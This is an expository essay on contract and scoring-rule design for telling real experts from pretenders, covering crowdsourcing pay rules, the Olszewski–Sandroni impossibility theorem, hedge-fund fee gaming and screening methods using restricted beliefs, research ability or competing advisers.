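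Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, looked for the curve that makes research worth the most to the adviser when an honest adviser's expected pay must stay between 0 and 1. If the principal knows exactly what the adviser could learn, the best curve for a yes-or-no question is a V with its point at the adviser's starting belief, which is a menu of two bets, one for the statement and one against it. In the example, the V makes the research worth 0.4, and a quadratic curve of the same height makes it worth 0.16. But if the adviser starts at 80% and could move to 70% or 90%, a V with its point at 50% makes the research worth nothing, while the quadratic curve still makes it worth 0.04. Chen and Yu find that the quadratic rule is best in one setting where the adviser can keep refining its estimate indefinitely, and that the logarithmic rule is best in another.

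In *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem* (Zermeño Vallés, 2012), the principal must make a decision, and the expert has no stake in it, has little money to lose, and must work to learn anything useful. Zermeño Vallés shows that a menu of pay rules is usually better than a single rule based on the decision and its result, because a menu separates the expert's incentive to work from the principal's decision.

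One of the examples is a gambler who hires an expert on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. Suppose each team starts with an even chance, but the odds on offer make the Celtics worth backing whenever their chance of winning is above 30%. The expert works hardest if the pay switches from a bet on the Lakers to a bet on the Celtics at 50%. Now suppose the expert's research puts the Celtics at 40%. The gambler should back the Celtics, but the expert would rather be paid if the Lakers win. The best menu allows exactly this combination, odd as it looks. Under a single pay rule, the expert's bet can change only when the gambler's does, so the gambler gets either less research or worse advice. (This assumes that research either succeeds and gives a fresh estimate, or fails and leaves the expert at 50%.)

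In another example, the principal may reject a project, and then nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. The expert's pay after a rejection therefore cannot depend on the project's success, so it is again a flat line. An adviser that abstains likewise leaves the principal with no answer to check. To give the expert enough reason to work, the principal may have to go ahead with some projects that it would otherwise reject, because only projects that go ahead test the expert's judgement.

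In this model, the best menu needs at most two bets and a fixed payment, provided that more effort brings better information with diminishing returns. The fixed payment is needed only if some decisions hide the outcome. When the project looks bad at the outset, a single pay rule does as well as a menu. Reichelstein (1989), in *Value of Communication in Agencies*, found something similar for agents who have private information before they sign. Under certain conditions, making each type of agent prefer its own contract restricts the principal so much that one contract for everyone is as good.

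### When the principal cannot impose fines

A wrong firm answer in the three-option menu loses the adviser 3 points, and many contracts can't include such a loss. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) gives an efficient method for computing menus when the agent may secretly gather information before acting, but it requires that the agent never has to pay the principal. The simplest remedy is to add 3 to every payment, so that a firm answer earns 4 if right and 0 if wrong, a tentative one earns 3.5 or 2.5, and abstaining earns 3. An adviser that knows nothing then gets paid for every question, as it does when abstaining earns credit.

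Some payment of this kind is unavoidable. At the threshold t, the adviser must be indifferent between answering and abstaining, so

pay for abstaining = t × pay if right + (1 − t) × pay if wrong.

If the reward for a wrong answer can't be negative, abstaining must earn at least t times the reward for a right answer. The credit version gives exactly this minimum.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, found a way to pay less when one worker answers many questions. They studied crowd workers, who label images or transcribe text online for small sums. The principal hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and bases the pay on those. Each right answer multiplies the pay by 1/t, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

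With a threshold of 1/2, three hidden questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. Two right answers and a skip earn 40 cents. Suppose a worker is 90%, 70% and 40% sure of the three answers. Answering only the first earns 10 × 2 × 0.9 = 18 cents on average. Answering the second as well multiplies that average by 1.4, to 25.2 cents. Answering the third would multiply it by 0.8, to about 20.2 cents, so the worker should skip that question.

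Shah and Zhou derive this harsh-looking rule from a weak requirement they call the no-free-lunch axiom. Under this axiom, a worker who attempts at least one of the hidden questions and gets every attempted one wrong receives the minimum payment. They prove that no other rule satisfies the axiom and also makes workers skip a question exactly when their confidence is below the threshold.

A case with two hidden questions and a minimum payment of zero shows why. Under the axiom, a worker who gets the first question wrong and skips the second receives nothing. By the equation above, that payment is a weighted average of what the worker would receive for getting the second question right and for getting it wrong. Neither amount can be negative, so both are zero. One wrong answer therefore reduces the pay to zero even when the other answer is right. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*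 (2015) adapts the axiom to workers who may select several options, where selecting all of them counts as abstaining. Again, only one rule satisfies the axiom.

The rule also pays guessers less than any other rule that gives the right incentives. Compare it with simply adding up credit for each question, on yes-or-no questions with a threshold of 3/4 and the same 80-cent maximum:

| Worker's behaviour on three hidden questions | Adding credit | Multiplying |
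|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer at random | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Skips every question | 60 cents | 33.75 cents |

With ten hidden questions, the figures for adding credit stay the same. If credit is multiplied instead, the guesser earns less than a tenth of a cent on average and the skipper about 4.5 cents.

This rule can leave even good workers unpaid. Someone who is 95% sure of their answer to each of ten hidden test questions should answer them all, but has a 40% chance of earning nothing, because one mistake forfeits all the pay. Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their luck evens out. It wouldn't even out for a consultant with one large contract.

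The scheme can also reward degrees of confidence. Suppose an adviser should switch from skipping to a tentative answer at a confidence of 1/2 and from a tentative to a firm answer at 5/6, and a firm answer should beat skipping above 3/4. Shah and Zhou's formulas then multiply the pay by 4/3 for a firm answer that is right and by 0 for one that is wrong. A tentative answer multiplies it by 7/6 if right and 5/6 if wrong. Dividing the payments of the three-option menu by 3 and adding 1 gives the same factors.

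Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They set nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech, and assigned 35 workers to each task under each of three arrangements, for a total of 945 workers. The first arrangement paid a fixed amount per right answer and had no "I'm not sure" button. The second added the button and the multiplying rule, and the third also asked for confidence levels. Under the two new arrangements, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and total pay was similar or lower in most tasks.

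Skipping also leaves the principal with fewer answers. To account for this, Shah and Zhou took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the skipping arrangement still produced fewer errors than the ordinary one, often half as many or fewer.

The experiment changed the button and the pay rule together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the incentives. Some workers might have skipped hard questions simply because they could. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that moderate changes to the payment amounts would have made much difference to workers who saw the scheme only briefly.

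They also tried to stop paying workers who contribute nothing. A slightly stronger axiom would give the minimum payment to anyone who gets none of the hidden questions right, including those who skip them all. No payment rule can satisfy this axiom and still make every worker skip when unsure. If skipping every question earns only the minimum, a worker who knows nothing loses nothing by guessing, just as under right-or-wrong grading.

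## Why a pretender can accept any contract an expert would accept

Shah and Zhou could not fine their crowd workers, so uninformed workers risked nothing by guessing. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, proved that under quite general conditions, even a principal who can impose fines cannot deter pretenders without also deterring some experts. If every informed expert gains by accepting a contract, an adviser who knows nothing can also gain from it on average, however things turn out.

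Suppose the principal wants to know how likely a volcano is to erupt this year. The adviser states a probability q in January. In December the adviser receives or pays an amount that depends only on q and on whether the volcano erupted. An expert knows the true probability p of an eruption, and a pretender knows nothing about it. (Here p is the chance of an eruption, not the chance that an answer is right.) The principal wants a contract that every expert accepts and the pretender refuses. The theorem has four premises:

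- Experts may hold any probability. The true chance could be 3%, 50% or 100%, and the principal can't rule out any of these in advance.
- All experts must accept. Whatever the true probability is, an expert who knows it must expect to gain by at least some small fixed amount.
- Experts tell the truth. Once they have accepted, they state p even if another number would pay better.
- The pretender is extremely cautious. It accepts only if it expects to gain in the worst case, whatever the true probability turns out to be.

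Olszewski and Sandroni show that the result also holds for experts who know p only to within a narrow range, as long as having to pay the principal anything leaves the adviser worse off by at least some minimum amount, for example because making a payment takes time.

### A contract that a coin toss defeats

One contract in the paper seems to meet the principal's needs. If the adviser states a probability q of at least 0.5, the contract pays (1 − q)² + 1.1 after an eruption and q² − 1.4 after a quiet year. If q is below 0.5, it pays (1 − q)² − 1.4 after an eruption and q² + 1.1 after a quiet year. The last column of the table gives the average pay of an honest expert, who states the true probability as q.

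| Stated probability q | Pay after an eruption | Pay after a quiet year | Honest expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | −0.91 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | −1.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | −0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −0.40 | 1.10 |

Every honest expert gains at least 0.1 on average, but every statement loses at least 0.4 if the year goes the other way. A pretender who judged each statement by its worst case would therefore turn the contract down. Even if it could narrow the chance to between 20% and 80%, it would find no single statement safe.

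The pretender can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether to state 0 or 1. If the volcano erupts, stating 1 earns 1.1 and stating 0 loses 0.4, so the average is (1.1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.35. If it does not erupt, the two payments swap and the average is again 0.35. The pretender may still lose 0.4, but the chance of that, which it could not estimate before, is now 1/2 whether or not the volcano erupts.

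On average, the pretender now earns more than an honest expert who knows that the chance of an eruption is 50%. The pretender has no idea how likely an eruption is, but tells the principal that it is either certain or impossible.

### A game against nature

The coin toss works because of this contract's particular terms, but for any contract that satisfies the premises, some way of choosing a statement at random works. To prove this, Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a game between the adviser and nature. Nature chooses the probability of an eruption, and the adviser chooses a statement. The adviser wins whatever the contract pays on average and nature loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

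Suppose first that nature chooses a probability and the adviser sees it before reporting. The adviser is then in the expert's position and can report that probability truthfully. Every expert gains from the contract, so an adviser who does this gains too, whatever probability nature chooses.

The pretender has to choose without seeing nature's move, which is like moving first. Moving first is usually a handicap. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows a hand first always loses to a competent opponent. But a player who plays each hand with probability 1/3 can safely reveal those odds, because every reply does equally well on average. The minimax theorem extends this to a very wide class of zero-sum games. If the players can randomise, a player who has to reveal its odds first can guarantee as much as one who sees the other side's odds before choosing.

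The expert's advantage over the pretender is only that it sees nature's odds, since it doesn't know whether the volcano will actually erupt. By the minimax theorem, this advantage adds nothing to what an adviser can guarantee. Some random choice of statements must therefore gain on average against every probability nature could pick. Those include 0 and 1, so the pretender gains whether or not the volcano erupts. If every expert gains at least 0.1, the proof gives the pretender at least 0.05. (It halves the figure because the best random choice may be one that the pretender can approach but never quite reach.)

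The same argument can be drawn on the graph used for menus of bets, where the convex curve G follows the highest line at each p. If every expert gains, G is above zero everywhere. The curve looks like a bowl, and the pretender needs only to find the bottom. In the example, the line for stating 1 rises from −0.4 to 1.1 and the line for stating 0 falls from 1.1 to −0.4. They cross at p = 0.5, at a height of 0.35, and mixing them equally gives a flat line at that height. A flat line pays the same average amount whatever the volcano does. (If G is lowest at one end, the line that touches it there pays at least that much under either outcome.)

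If the graph of the expert's expected payoff is smooth at its lowest point, the pretender can guarantee that payoff without randomizing. Suppose the contract uses the quadratic rule with a fixed fee, paying 0.3 minus the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there is an eruption and 0 if there isn't. An expert who knows that the chance of an eruption is p earns 0.3 − p(1 − p) on average, which is never less than 0.05. The pretender can state 0.5 and earn 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 for certain. If the principal cuts the fee to 0.2, the pretender can no longer avoid an expected loss in the worst case, so it refuses. An expert also refuses if p is between about 28% and 72%.

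### Longer records

Olszewski and Sandroni show that the theorem still holds when the principal gathers more evidence by watching the volcano for decades instead of a single year. At the start, the adviser states a theory that gives the probability of an eruption in every future year after every possible history. Each year, either side may pay the other, depending on the theory and on everything that has happened so far. If every expert who knows the true theory gains by some minimum amount, a pretender can choose a theory at random in a way that gains on average under every possible sequence of eruptions and quiet years.

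Ten years, each with or without an eruption, can unfold in 1,024 ways, and we can treat each sequence as a single outcome of a larger game. An expert knows the odds of these outcomes but not which one will occur, so the comparison between expert and pretender is the same as before. For an endless record, Olszewski and Sandroni also require that the payments under any given theory stay within some limit and that advisers value later payments less than earlier ones. Events in the distant future then have little effect on the total value of the payments, so they can use the minimax theorem again.

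The proof shows that a suitable random choice exists, but not how to find it. Finding it is easy with one year and two outcomes, but a real pretender might not manage it with 1,024 outcomes and a complicated contract.

The same problem arises when a forecaster is tested instead of paid, because a test is in effect a contract that rewards the forecaster for passing. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) note in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* that forecasters can often pass a common test, calibration, without knowing the true probabilities.

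### Which premises matter

The assumption that experts are honest favours the principal, because a real contract would have to reward honesty as well as attract experts, and fewer contracts do both. In the example, an expert who knows that the chance of an eruption is 70% earns 0.56 on average by saying so, but 0.65 by claiming that an eruption is certain, because the contract adds the squared distance that the quadratic rule subtracts. The proof doesn't depend on honesty. It requires only that each expert can make some statement from which it expects to gain.

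Olszewski and Sandroni also assume that the principal is willing to pay large amounts to learn the probability, so the failure isn't due to a tight budget.

The pretender's caution also helps the principal, because a bolder pretender would accept more contracts. Whitmeyer and Zhang consider pretenders who do have a belief about the probability, however baseless. They show that the most a pretender can guarantee itself by randomising equals the least it could expect to earn under any such belief. So if every expert would accept a contract, it is also worth accepting for a pretender, whatever it believes. In the example, a pretender who thinks the chance of an eruption is 20% can state 0 and expect to earn 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

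Random statements therefore matter mainly for a pretender with no belief at all, whose decision depends on the order in which it reasons. Olszewski and Sandroni's pretender first averages over the coin toss and then looks for the worst case. If it looked for the worst case after the coin landed, it would see a possible loss of 0.4 and refuse the contract. They justify their order by pointing out that the pretender knows the odds of its own coin. That seems right for someone deciding whether to sign, although a nervous pretender might well use the other order. Kevin Bryan, quoted in a review in the online journal Jotwell, defends worst-case reasoning itself as sensible for a charlatan who knows nothing about the true probabilities.

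Attitudes to risk could also affect whether a pretender accepts a contract. The theorem assumes that the expert and the pretender have the same utility function. A pretender who disliked risk much more than the experts did might refuse a gamble between 1.1 and −0.4 that the experts would accept.

The result depends much more on the first two premises, that experts may hold any probability and that all of them must accept the contract. An expert might study a volcano for years and know that the chance of an eruption is exactly 50%, but someone who has never heard of the volcano would give the same forecast. Any contract good enough to attract that expert is therefore also good enough for the pretender.

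Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, object that the theorem requires a contract to be profitable even for an expert whose forecast would not change the principal's decision. If the authorities evacuate a village whenever the chance of an eruption is above 5%, and would evacuate it anyway without advice, they gain nothing by learning that the chance is 50%. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, accordingly restrict the experts whom the contract has to attract.

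The theorem also concerns one adviser at a time, who learns nothing new after signing. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) shows that setting two advisers' forecasts against each other can deter a cautious pretender. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that some separation of experts from pretenders is possible when only the experts can gather further information.

### Why insurers can separate their customers

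Insurers separate high-risk customers from low-risk ones with a deductible, which costs high-risk customers more. Nothing similar separates pretenders from experts, although a contract for advice can separate experts who hold different beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an expert who believes the chance of an eruption is 30% states 0.3, and one who believes it is 70% states 0.7.

Any probability a pretender might believe is one that some expert could also believe, and that expert would value the contract in exactly the same way. The principal therefore has no term that works like an insurance deductible by costing the pretender more than it costs every expert. An insurer would face the same problem if it had to design a policy that appealed to all customers who knew their own risk, whatever it was, but not to those who had never thought about it.

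The insurer also has an easier aim. It is happy for both groups to buy insurance as long as they choose different policies, whereas the principal wants the pretender to stay away altogether. Offering a menu doesn't help the principal, because choosing from a menu is another way of making a statement. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove their version of the theorem for contracts that let the adviser choose from almost any set of messages, which covers menus.

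### Fund managers who fake a record

Investors have a similar problem with fund managers, except that they see only returns and no forecasts. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) is about hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often don't tell investors how they make money. A typical manager takes 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above a benchmark, and pays nothing back after a loss. Foster and Young prove that, whenever fees include no penalties, a manager with no skill can earn at least as much as the most skilled one, relative to the returns each can be expected to deliver.

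The unskilled manager, or mimic, does this by selling options. The ones used here pay their buyers a fixed sum if some event happens by a certain date, such as the stock market falling below a given level. Suppose a skilled manager beats a safe bond by 10% every year. A mimic with a fund of $100 million can produce the same record as follows:

1. Find an event with a 1 in 11 chance of happening, and sell options on it that pay out $110 million in total.
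2. At a fair price these options bring in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, enough to cover the payout.
3. With probability 10/11 the event doesn't happen, and the fund has grown by 10%. With probability 1/11 it does, and the fund loses everything.

The average result is 10/11 of $110 million, or $100 million, so the mimic adds no value on average. The options can expire within a day or so, and the mimic can hold the bond for the rest of the year. If the bond yields 5%, a surviving fund reports a return of 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155), the same as the skilled manager's. Investors see identical records from the two managers until one of the funds collapses.

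The mimic repeats the gamble every year, so its chance of surviving for ten years is (10/11)¹⁰, or 38.6%. Foster and Young calculate that under the usual fees it can expect to earn more than $40 million over that time, compared with more than $80 million for the skilled manager. They also calculate that a manager who fakes only an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of surviving for ten years and a 55% chance of surviving for twenty.

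As with the volcano, more data doesn't help. If investors demand daily reports, the mimic can take a tiny gamble each day instead of a larger one each year, and its chance of lasting ten years stays the same. Holding back the 20% bonus until the end doesn't help much either. A fund that survives will have grown to about $352 million by then and will pay a bonus of about $43 million. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of getting that far, so it can expect about $17 million from the bonus, on top of its annual fees.

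Penalties do change the calculation, because they give the mimic something to lose. To make sure that a manager can pay, investors would have to hold a deposit. Suppose the deposit is $10 million, investors keep it if the fund collapses, and the manager receives the whole fee at the end of ten years. Ignoring ordinary interest, the mimic has a 38.6% chance of collecting the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so it will refuse any fee below about $15.9 million.

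The skilled manager never loses the deposit but cannot invest it for ten years. At an extra 10% a year it would have grown to $25.9 million, so the skilled manager gives up about $15.9 million and, like the mimic, refuses any fee below that. The lowest fee each would accept is always the same. If the deposit is D, the fee is F and the record to be matched multiplies money by X, the skilled manager accepts when F > D(X − 1). The mimic collects the fee with probability 1/X, so it accepts when F/X > D(1 − 1/X), and multiplying both sides by X gives the same condition. Any penalty that keeps out the mimic therefore also keeps out the skilled manager.

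The reason differs from the one in Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem, where the expert and the pretender both get nothing if they refuse. Here, the skilled manager has the advantage of never having to forfeit the deposit, but this is cancelled out because the manager could earn more than the mimic by investing that money instead. The argument assumes that skilled managers can earn as much on their own money as on their clients', and that the mimic cares only about its average earnings. Foster and Young defend the second assumption by noting that a cautious mimic could run several funds with independent gambles. Lagziel and Lehrer (2021), in *Transferable deposits as a screening mechanism*, later designed a scheme for a single investment period that only the best managers accept.

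In the published version of their paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by past returns alone. They add that recovering bonuses after losses won't stop the gaming either, unless investors can also see what the manager holds. An auditor of the mimic's books might notice the options, although Foster and Young think a manager could easily disguise them.

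## When experts and pretenders choose differently

Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem depends on an expert and a pretender being able to hold the same belief, such as a 50% chance of an eruption. If all they do after signing is state that number, every contract is worth the same to both. To tell them apart, the principal needs a subject on which no expert would share the pretender's belief, research that only an expert can do, or a second adviser to compare with the first. Economists have proved a theorem for each of these.

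### Beliefs that no expert holds

Suppose everyone knows that a volcano's magma chamber is equally likely to be full or empty. If it is full, the chance of an eruption this year is 0.9, and if it is empty, 0.1. An expert can tell which it is, but a pretender can't, so the pretender averages the two chances and gives 0.5, an answer no expert would give.

The principal pays a quadratic score minus a fee of 0.6. The score is 1 minus twice the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

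| Adviser | States | Pay after an eruption | Pay after a quiet year | Average, by its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, chamber full | 0.9 | 0.38 | −1.22 | +0.22 |
| Expert, chamber empty | 0.1 | −1.22 | 0.38 | +0.22 |
| Pretender | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Bluffing makes things worse for the pretender. If it states 0.9, or tosses a coin between 0.9 and 0.1, it expects to lose 0.42.

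These payments are exactly double those in the earlier contract that also turned away every expert between about 28% and 72%. The same terms work here because no experts fall in that range.

Babaioff and colleagues prove a general version in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*. The principal and the pretender both know which beliefs an expert might hold and how likely each one is. The pretender knows nothing more, so its own belief is the average of these, weighted by likelihood. According to Whitmeyer and Zhang's summary, screening is possible when no expert could hold that average belief.

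A simple contract shows why. The principal pays the adviser the squared error of the average forecast minus the squared error of the adviser's own forecast, and charges a small fee. If the average forecast is m, an honest expert who knows the chance is p expects to earn (p − m)² minus the fee. A pretender who believes the chance is m can't expect to beat the average, so it expects to lose the fee. In the example, (0.9 − 0.5)² is 0.16, so a fee of 0.05 leaves the expert with 0.11. Doubling the payments and the fee gives the figures in the table. The contract works as long as every belief an expert might hold is far enough from m that (p − m)² exceeds the fee.

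If experts could hold any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the average would always lie in that range, so some expert would agree with the pretender. A set that contains every average of its members is convex, and Babaioff and colleagues' conditions depend on how far the set of expert beliefs is from being convex.

Settled facts meet the condition most easily. A treaty either was or was not signed in 1774, so a historian who knows the answer gives a probability of 0 or 1, and a pretender gives something in between. Dasgupta (2023) models a teacher or interviewer who tests a candidate on a single such fact, and considers every test that gives the candidate a reason to reveal what they know. The condition is harder to meet when the historian only half-remembers the fact. Under the contract in the table, a historian who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.02 and so refuses, as the pretender does.

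### Is the expert who says 50% worth paying?

Now suppose the chamber is occasionally half full, which makes the chance of an eruption exactly 50%, and an expert can tell when this happens. The expert then expects to lose 0.10 under the contract, just as the pretender does, so the principal turns away someone with real knowledge.

Babaioff and colleagues reply that knowing a hidden probability does not by itself make someone a valuable expert. Suppose evacuating a town costs 3 and an eruption with people still in the town costs 10. A mayor who thinks the chance of an eruption is 50% will evacuate. An expert who says the chance is 10% changes that decision and reduces the expected cost from 3 to 1. An expert who says 50%, as in the earlier village example, changes nothing, because the mayor already acts as if the chance were 50%. The same is true of any other decision that depends only on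 the chance of an eruption this year.

The reply is convincing for a single decision of this kind, but less so when the principal has other choices to make. A mayor who learns that 50% is the true figure, and not just an average of 10% and 90%, can stop paying for surveys of the magma chamber. The difference also matters over two years, because the chance of eruptions in both years is 25% if the annual chance is 50%, but 41% if the annual chance is equally likely to be 10% in both years or 90% in both.

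A principal who cares about two years can also bring back the excluded expert by waiting two years before paying. Suppose the chance of an eruption is the same every year, the years are independent, and the pretender considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The pretender then gives no eruptions, one eruption and two eruptions a probability of 1/3 each. An expert who knows that the annual chance is 50% gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. No annual chance gives all three outcomes a probability of 1/3, so no expert agrees with the pretender. If the principal scores forecasts of the number of eruptions by adding up the three squared errors, every expert expects to beat the pretender's forecast by at least 0.04. With a fee of 0.02, every expert therefore accepts the contract and the pretender declines it.

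This is consistent with the theorem on longer records, which allows an expert to hold any theory about the sequence of eruptions, including one that gives the pretender's equal thirds. Here the principal knows that the annual chance of an eruption is constant and the years are independent, which rules out such theories.

Whether experts and pretenders choose differently depends as much on pretenders not being overconfident as on the restriction on experts. In the magma chamber example, a pretender who is 80% sure, without good reason, that the chamber is full puts the chance of an eruption at 0.74, so it expects to gain about 0.02 and signs the contract. Babaioff and colleagues exclude this case by defining an uninformed adviser as one who knows nothing more than the principal does, which in their model also determines its beliefs.

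### Knowing how to look

In a December 2026 version of their paper, Whitmeyer and Zhang define expertise as the ability to find things out. A specialist and a non-specialist may give the same odds on the result of a clinical trial, but only the specialist can design a pilot study that would refine that estimate. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite research on geopolitical forecasting tournaments, in which people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. How often they revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, so a test of initial beliefs would have missed this skill.

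Under the contract, the adviser receives a payment u, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty d if that outcome occurs. An expert, unlike a pretender, can do research between signing and naming the outcome.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to the volcano. The annual chance of an eruption is either 3/4 or 1/4, and a survey of the ground identifies the right one 3/4 of the time. Let u be 7.5, d be 16 and the cost of the survey 1. An expert and a pretender both start by thinking the two cases are equally likely, so both put the chance of an eruption at 50%.

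The pretender has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty, whichever outcome it names. The expert does the survey and names the outcome that the survey result makes less likely. If the survey is right (3/4 of the time), that outcome occurs with probability 1/4. If the survey is wrong (1/4 of the time), it occurs with probability 3/4. The expert therefore pays the penalty with probability 3/16 + 3/16 = 3/8.

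| Adviser who starts at 50% | Chance of penalty | Expected penalty | Cost of survey | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3/8 | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Pretender | 1/2 | 8 | None | −0.5 |

The expert accepts the contract and the pretender refuses it, although they hold the same belief when they decide. Experts with other starting beliefs also accept. They expect to earn 0.5 if they do the survey, and more if they skip it when the odds already look lopsided enough. For example, an expert who starts out 70% sure of a quiet year names one without doing the survey and expects 7.5 − 0.3 × 16 = 2.7, so the contract gives that expert no reason to use its skill.

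The penalty has to be large because raising it makes research more valuable to the expert without making it more expensive. For the expert who starts at 50%, the survey reduces the chance of paying the penalty d by 1/8, so it is worth d/8. If d is 8 or less, the survey is worth no more than it costs, and no payment u can attract the expert without also attracting the pretender.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove the general result under one main assumption. Every expert who starts near the beliefs at which the contract is worth least must be able to reduce their chance of paying the penalty by at least a known amount ε, at a cost of at most a known amount K. The principal can then set a penalty above K/ε and a payment low enough to deter a pretender who holds one of those beliefs.

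### Pretenders who still accept

If experts can't do research, Olszewski and Sandroni's impossibility result applies again. The paper also proves that, even if experts can do research, any contract they all accept would also be accepted by a pretender with certain beliefs.

This is because research leaves an expert with some belief, and a pretender could have held that belief from the start. If accepting the contract meant an expected loss at every possible belief, an expert would expect to lose after any research too, and would also have paid for the research. In the example, an expert starts at 50%, and the survey moves their estimate of the chance of an eruption to either 5/8 or 3/8. A pretender who believes 5/8 for no reason expects 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, which is one point more than the expert gets, because the pretender saves the cost of the survey.

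The contract in the example deters only pretenders who put the chance between about 47% and 53%. A larger penalty widens the range, but not by much. With a penalty of 800 and a payment of 302, experts still accept, and the contract deters pretenders whose estimates are between about 38% and 62%. No version of this contract deters a pretender whose estimate is further from 50% than the survey would move an expert who started at 50%.

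This is still enough to deter the cautious pretender in Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem. Its best strategy is to toss a coin to choose which outcome to name. It then incurs the penalty with probability 1/2, whatever the volcano does, and loses 0.5 on average.

If the principal knows what the pretender believes, it can aim the contract at that belief. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) do this in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, an earlier version of the paper, by setting a different penalty for each outcome. Suppose the pretender puts the chance of an eruption at 80%. The principal pays the adviser 7 and charges it 10 if it names an eruption and one happens, or 40 if it names a quiet year and gets one. The pretender expects to be charged 8 whichever it names, which is more than the 7 it receives, so it refuses the contract.

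Suppose an expert who also starts at 80% can buy, for 1, a survey that predicts the outcome itself and is right 3/4 of the time. By naming the outcome that the survey predicts won't happen, the expert reduces the expected penalty to 4 and gains 2. But a pretender who thinks an eruption is 50% likely would now name an eruption, expect to pay 5, and accept the contract. The principal can shift the range of beliefs for which the contract deters pretenders, but can't extend it to every belief.

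The kind of research matters as well. In the main model, research reveals only which underlying chance is the true one. If some experts might already be certain that the chance is 50%, research has nothing to teach them, and the theorem no longer applies. (An expert who is at 50% only because 1/4 and 3/4 seem equally likely is no problem, whereas the contract for restricted beliefs would have turned that expert away.)

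Research directly about the outcome avoids the difficulty. In an example from the earlier version, a signal that costs 50 predicts the outcome correctly 3/4 of the time, the payment is 250 and the penalty is 600. An expert at 50% uses the signal to halve the chance of paying the penalty and gains 250 − 150 − 50 = 50 on average, while a pretender at 50% loses 50 on average. For a volcano, the signal might be tremors that begin shortly before an eruption, which even someone who knew that the long-run chance was exactly 50% could learn from.

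The pretender may also have some ability to do research. In the main example, a pretender who could reduce the chance of paying the penalty by three percentage points at no cost would still expect to lose slightly. The result depends on the difference between the two advisers' abilities. A higher penalty can deter a more capable pretender, but it also relies more heavily on the assumption that advisers care only about their average pay, since few real advisers would risk 800 for an expected gain of 1.

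### Scoring advisers against each other

A contract for restricted beliefs in effect makes the adviser compete with a fixed forecast, the average. An expert who agrees with that forecast can't beat it. Barreras and Riascos replace the fixed forecast with a second adviser's. Each adviser receives the rival's squared error minus its own, plus a small bonus.

If an honest expert knows that the chance of an eruption is p and the rival states r, the expert expects to gain (p − r)² plus the bonus. That is positive whatever the rival says, so every expert accepts, including one who knows that the chance is 50%. A pretender who states q against a rival who knows p expects the bonus minus (q − p)². Take a pretender who thinks that the chance could be 0.1 or 0.9. The safest statement is 0.5, which is 0.4 away from either, so an expert rival would beat it by 0.16. With a bonus of 0.1, the expected payments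 are:

| Adviser | Rival is an expert | Rival is a pretender who states 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Pretender who states 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.10 |

Randomising doesn't help the pretender, because spreading its statements around 0.5 increases its average squared error. If it judges the contract by the worst case, in which the rival is an expert, it refuses. When one adviser refuses, Barreras and Riascos treat the other as informed and offer it a separate contract that rewards honesty. When both accept, the worse forecaster pays the better one. The error terms cancel, so the principal pays two bonuses whatever the outcome.

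The bonus in the published proof is too large. It is half the squared distance between two forecasts the pretender finds plausible, which here is half of 0.64, or 0.32. The pretender could then state 0.5, lose 0.16 to an expert rival and still finish 0.16 ahead. The bonus has to be less than a quarter of the squared distance, and with that correction the argument works.

To find that distance, Barreras and Riascos suggest asking the advisers for two forecasts that they consider plausible, but a pretender has a reason to exaggerate it. If a pretender thinks that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.6 but names 0.1 and 0.9, the principal might set the bonus at 0.15. The pretender could then state 0.5 and lose at most 0.01 to an expert, for a net gain of at least 0.14. The principal would do better to choose a very small bonus without asking. An expert should accept any positive bonus in theory,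 although one that didn't cover the time spent on a forecast would attract few experts in practice.

A small bonus also helps against pretenders who are less cautious. With a bonus of 0.1, a pretender would accept if it thought its rival had less than a 62.5% chance of being an expert, because the likely gain against another pretender would outweigh the loss against an expert. With a bonus of 0.01, it would accept only if it thought that chance was below about 6%.

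### Slightly better informed

Few experts know a probability exactly, so the paper also covers advisers who know it only to within some margin. Barreras and Riascos show that if one adviser's margin is even slightly smaller than the other's, there is a contract that only the better informed adviser accepts.

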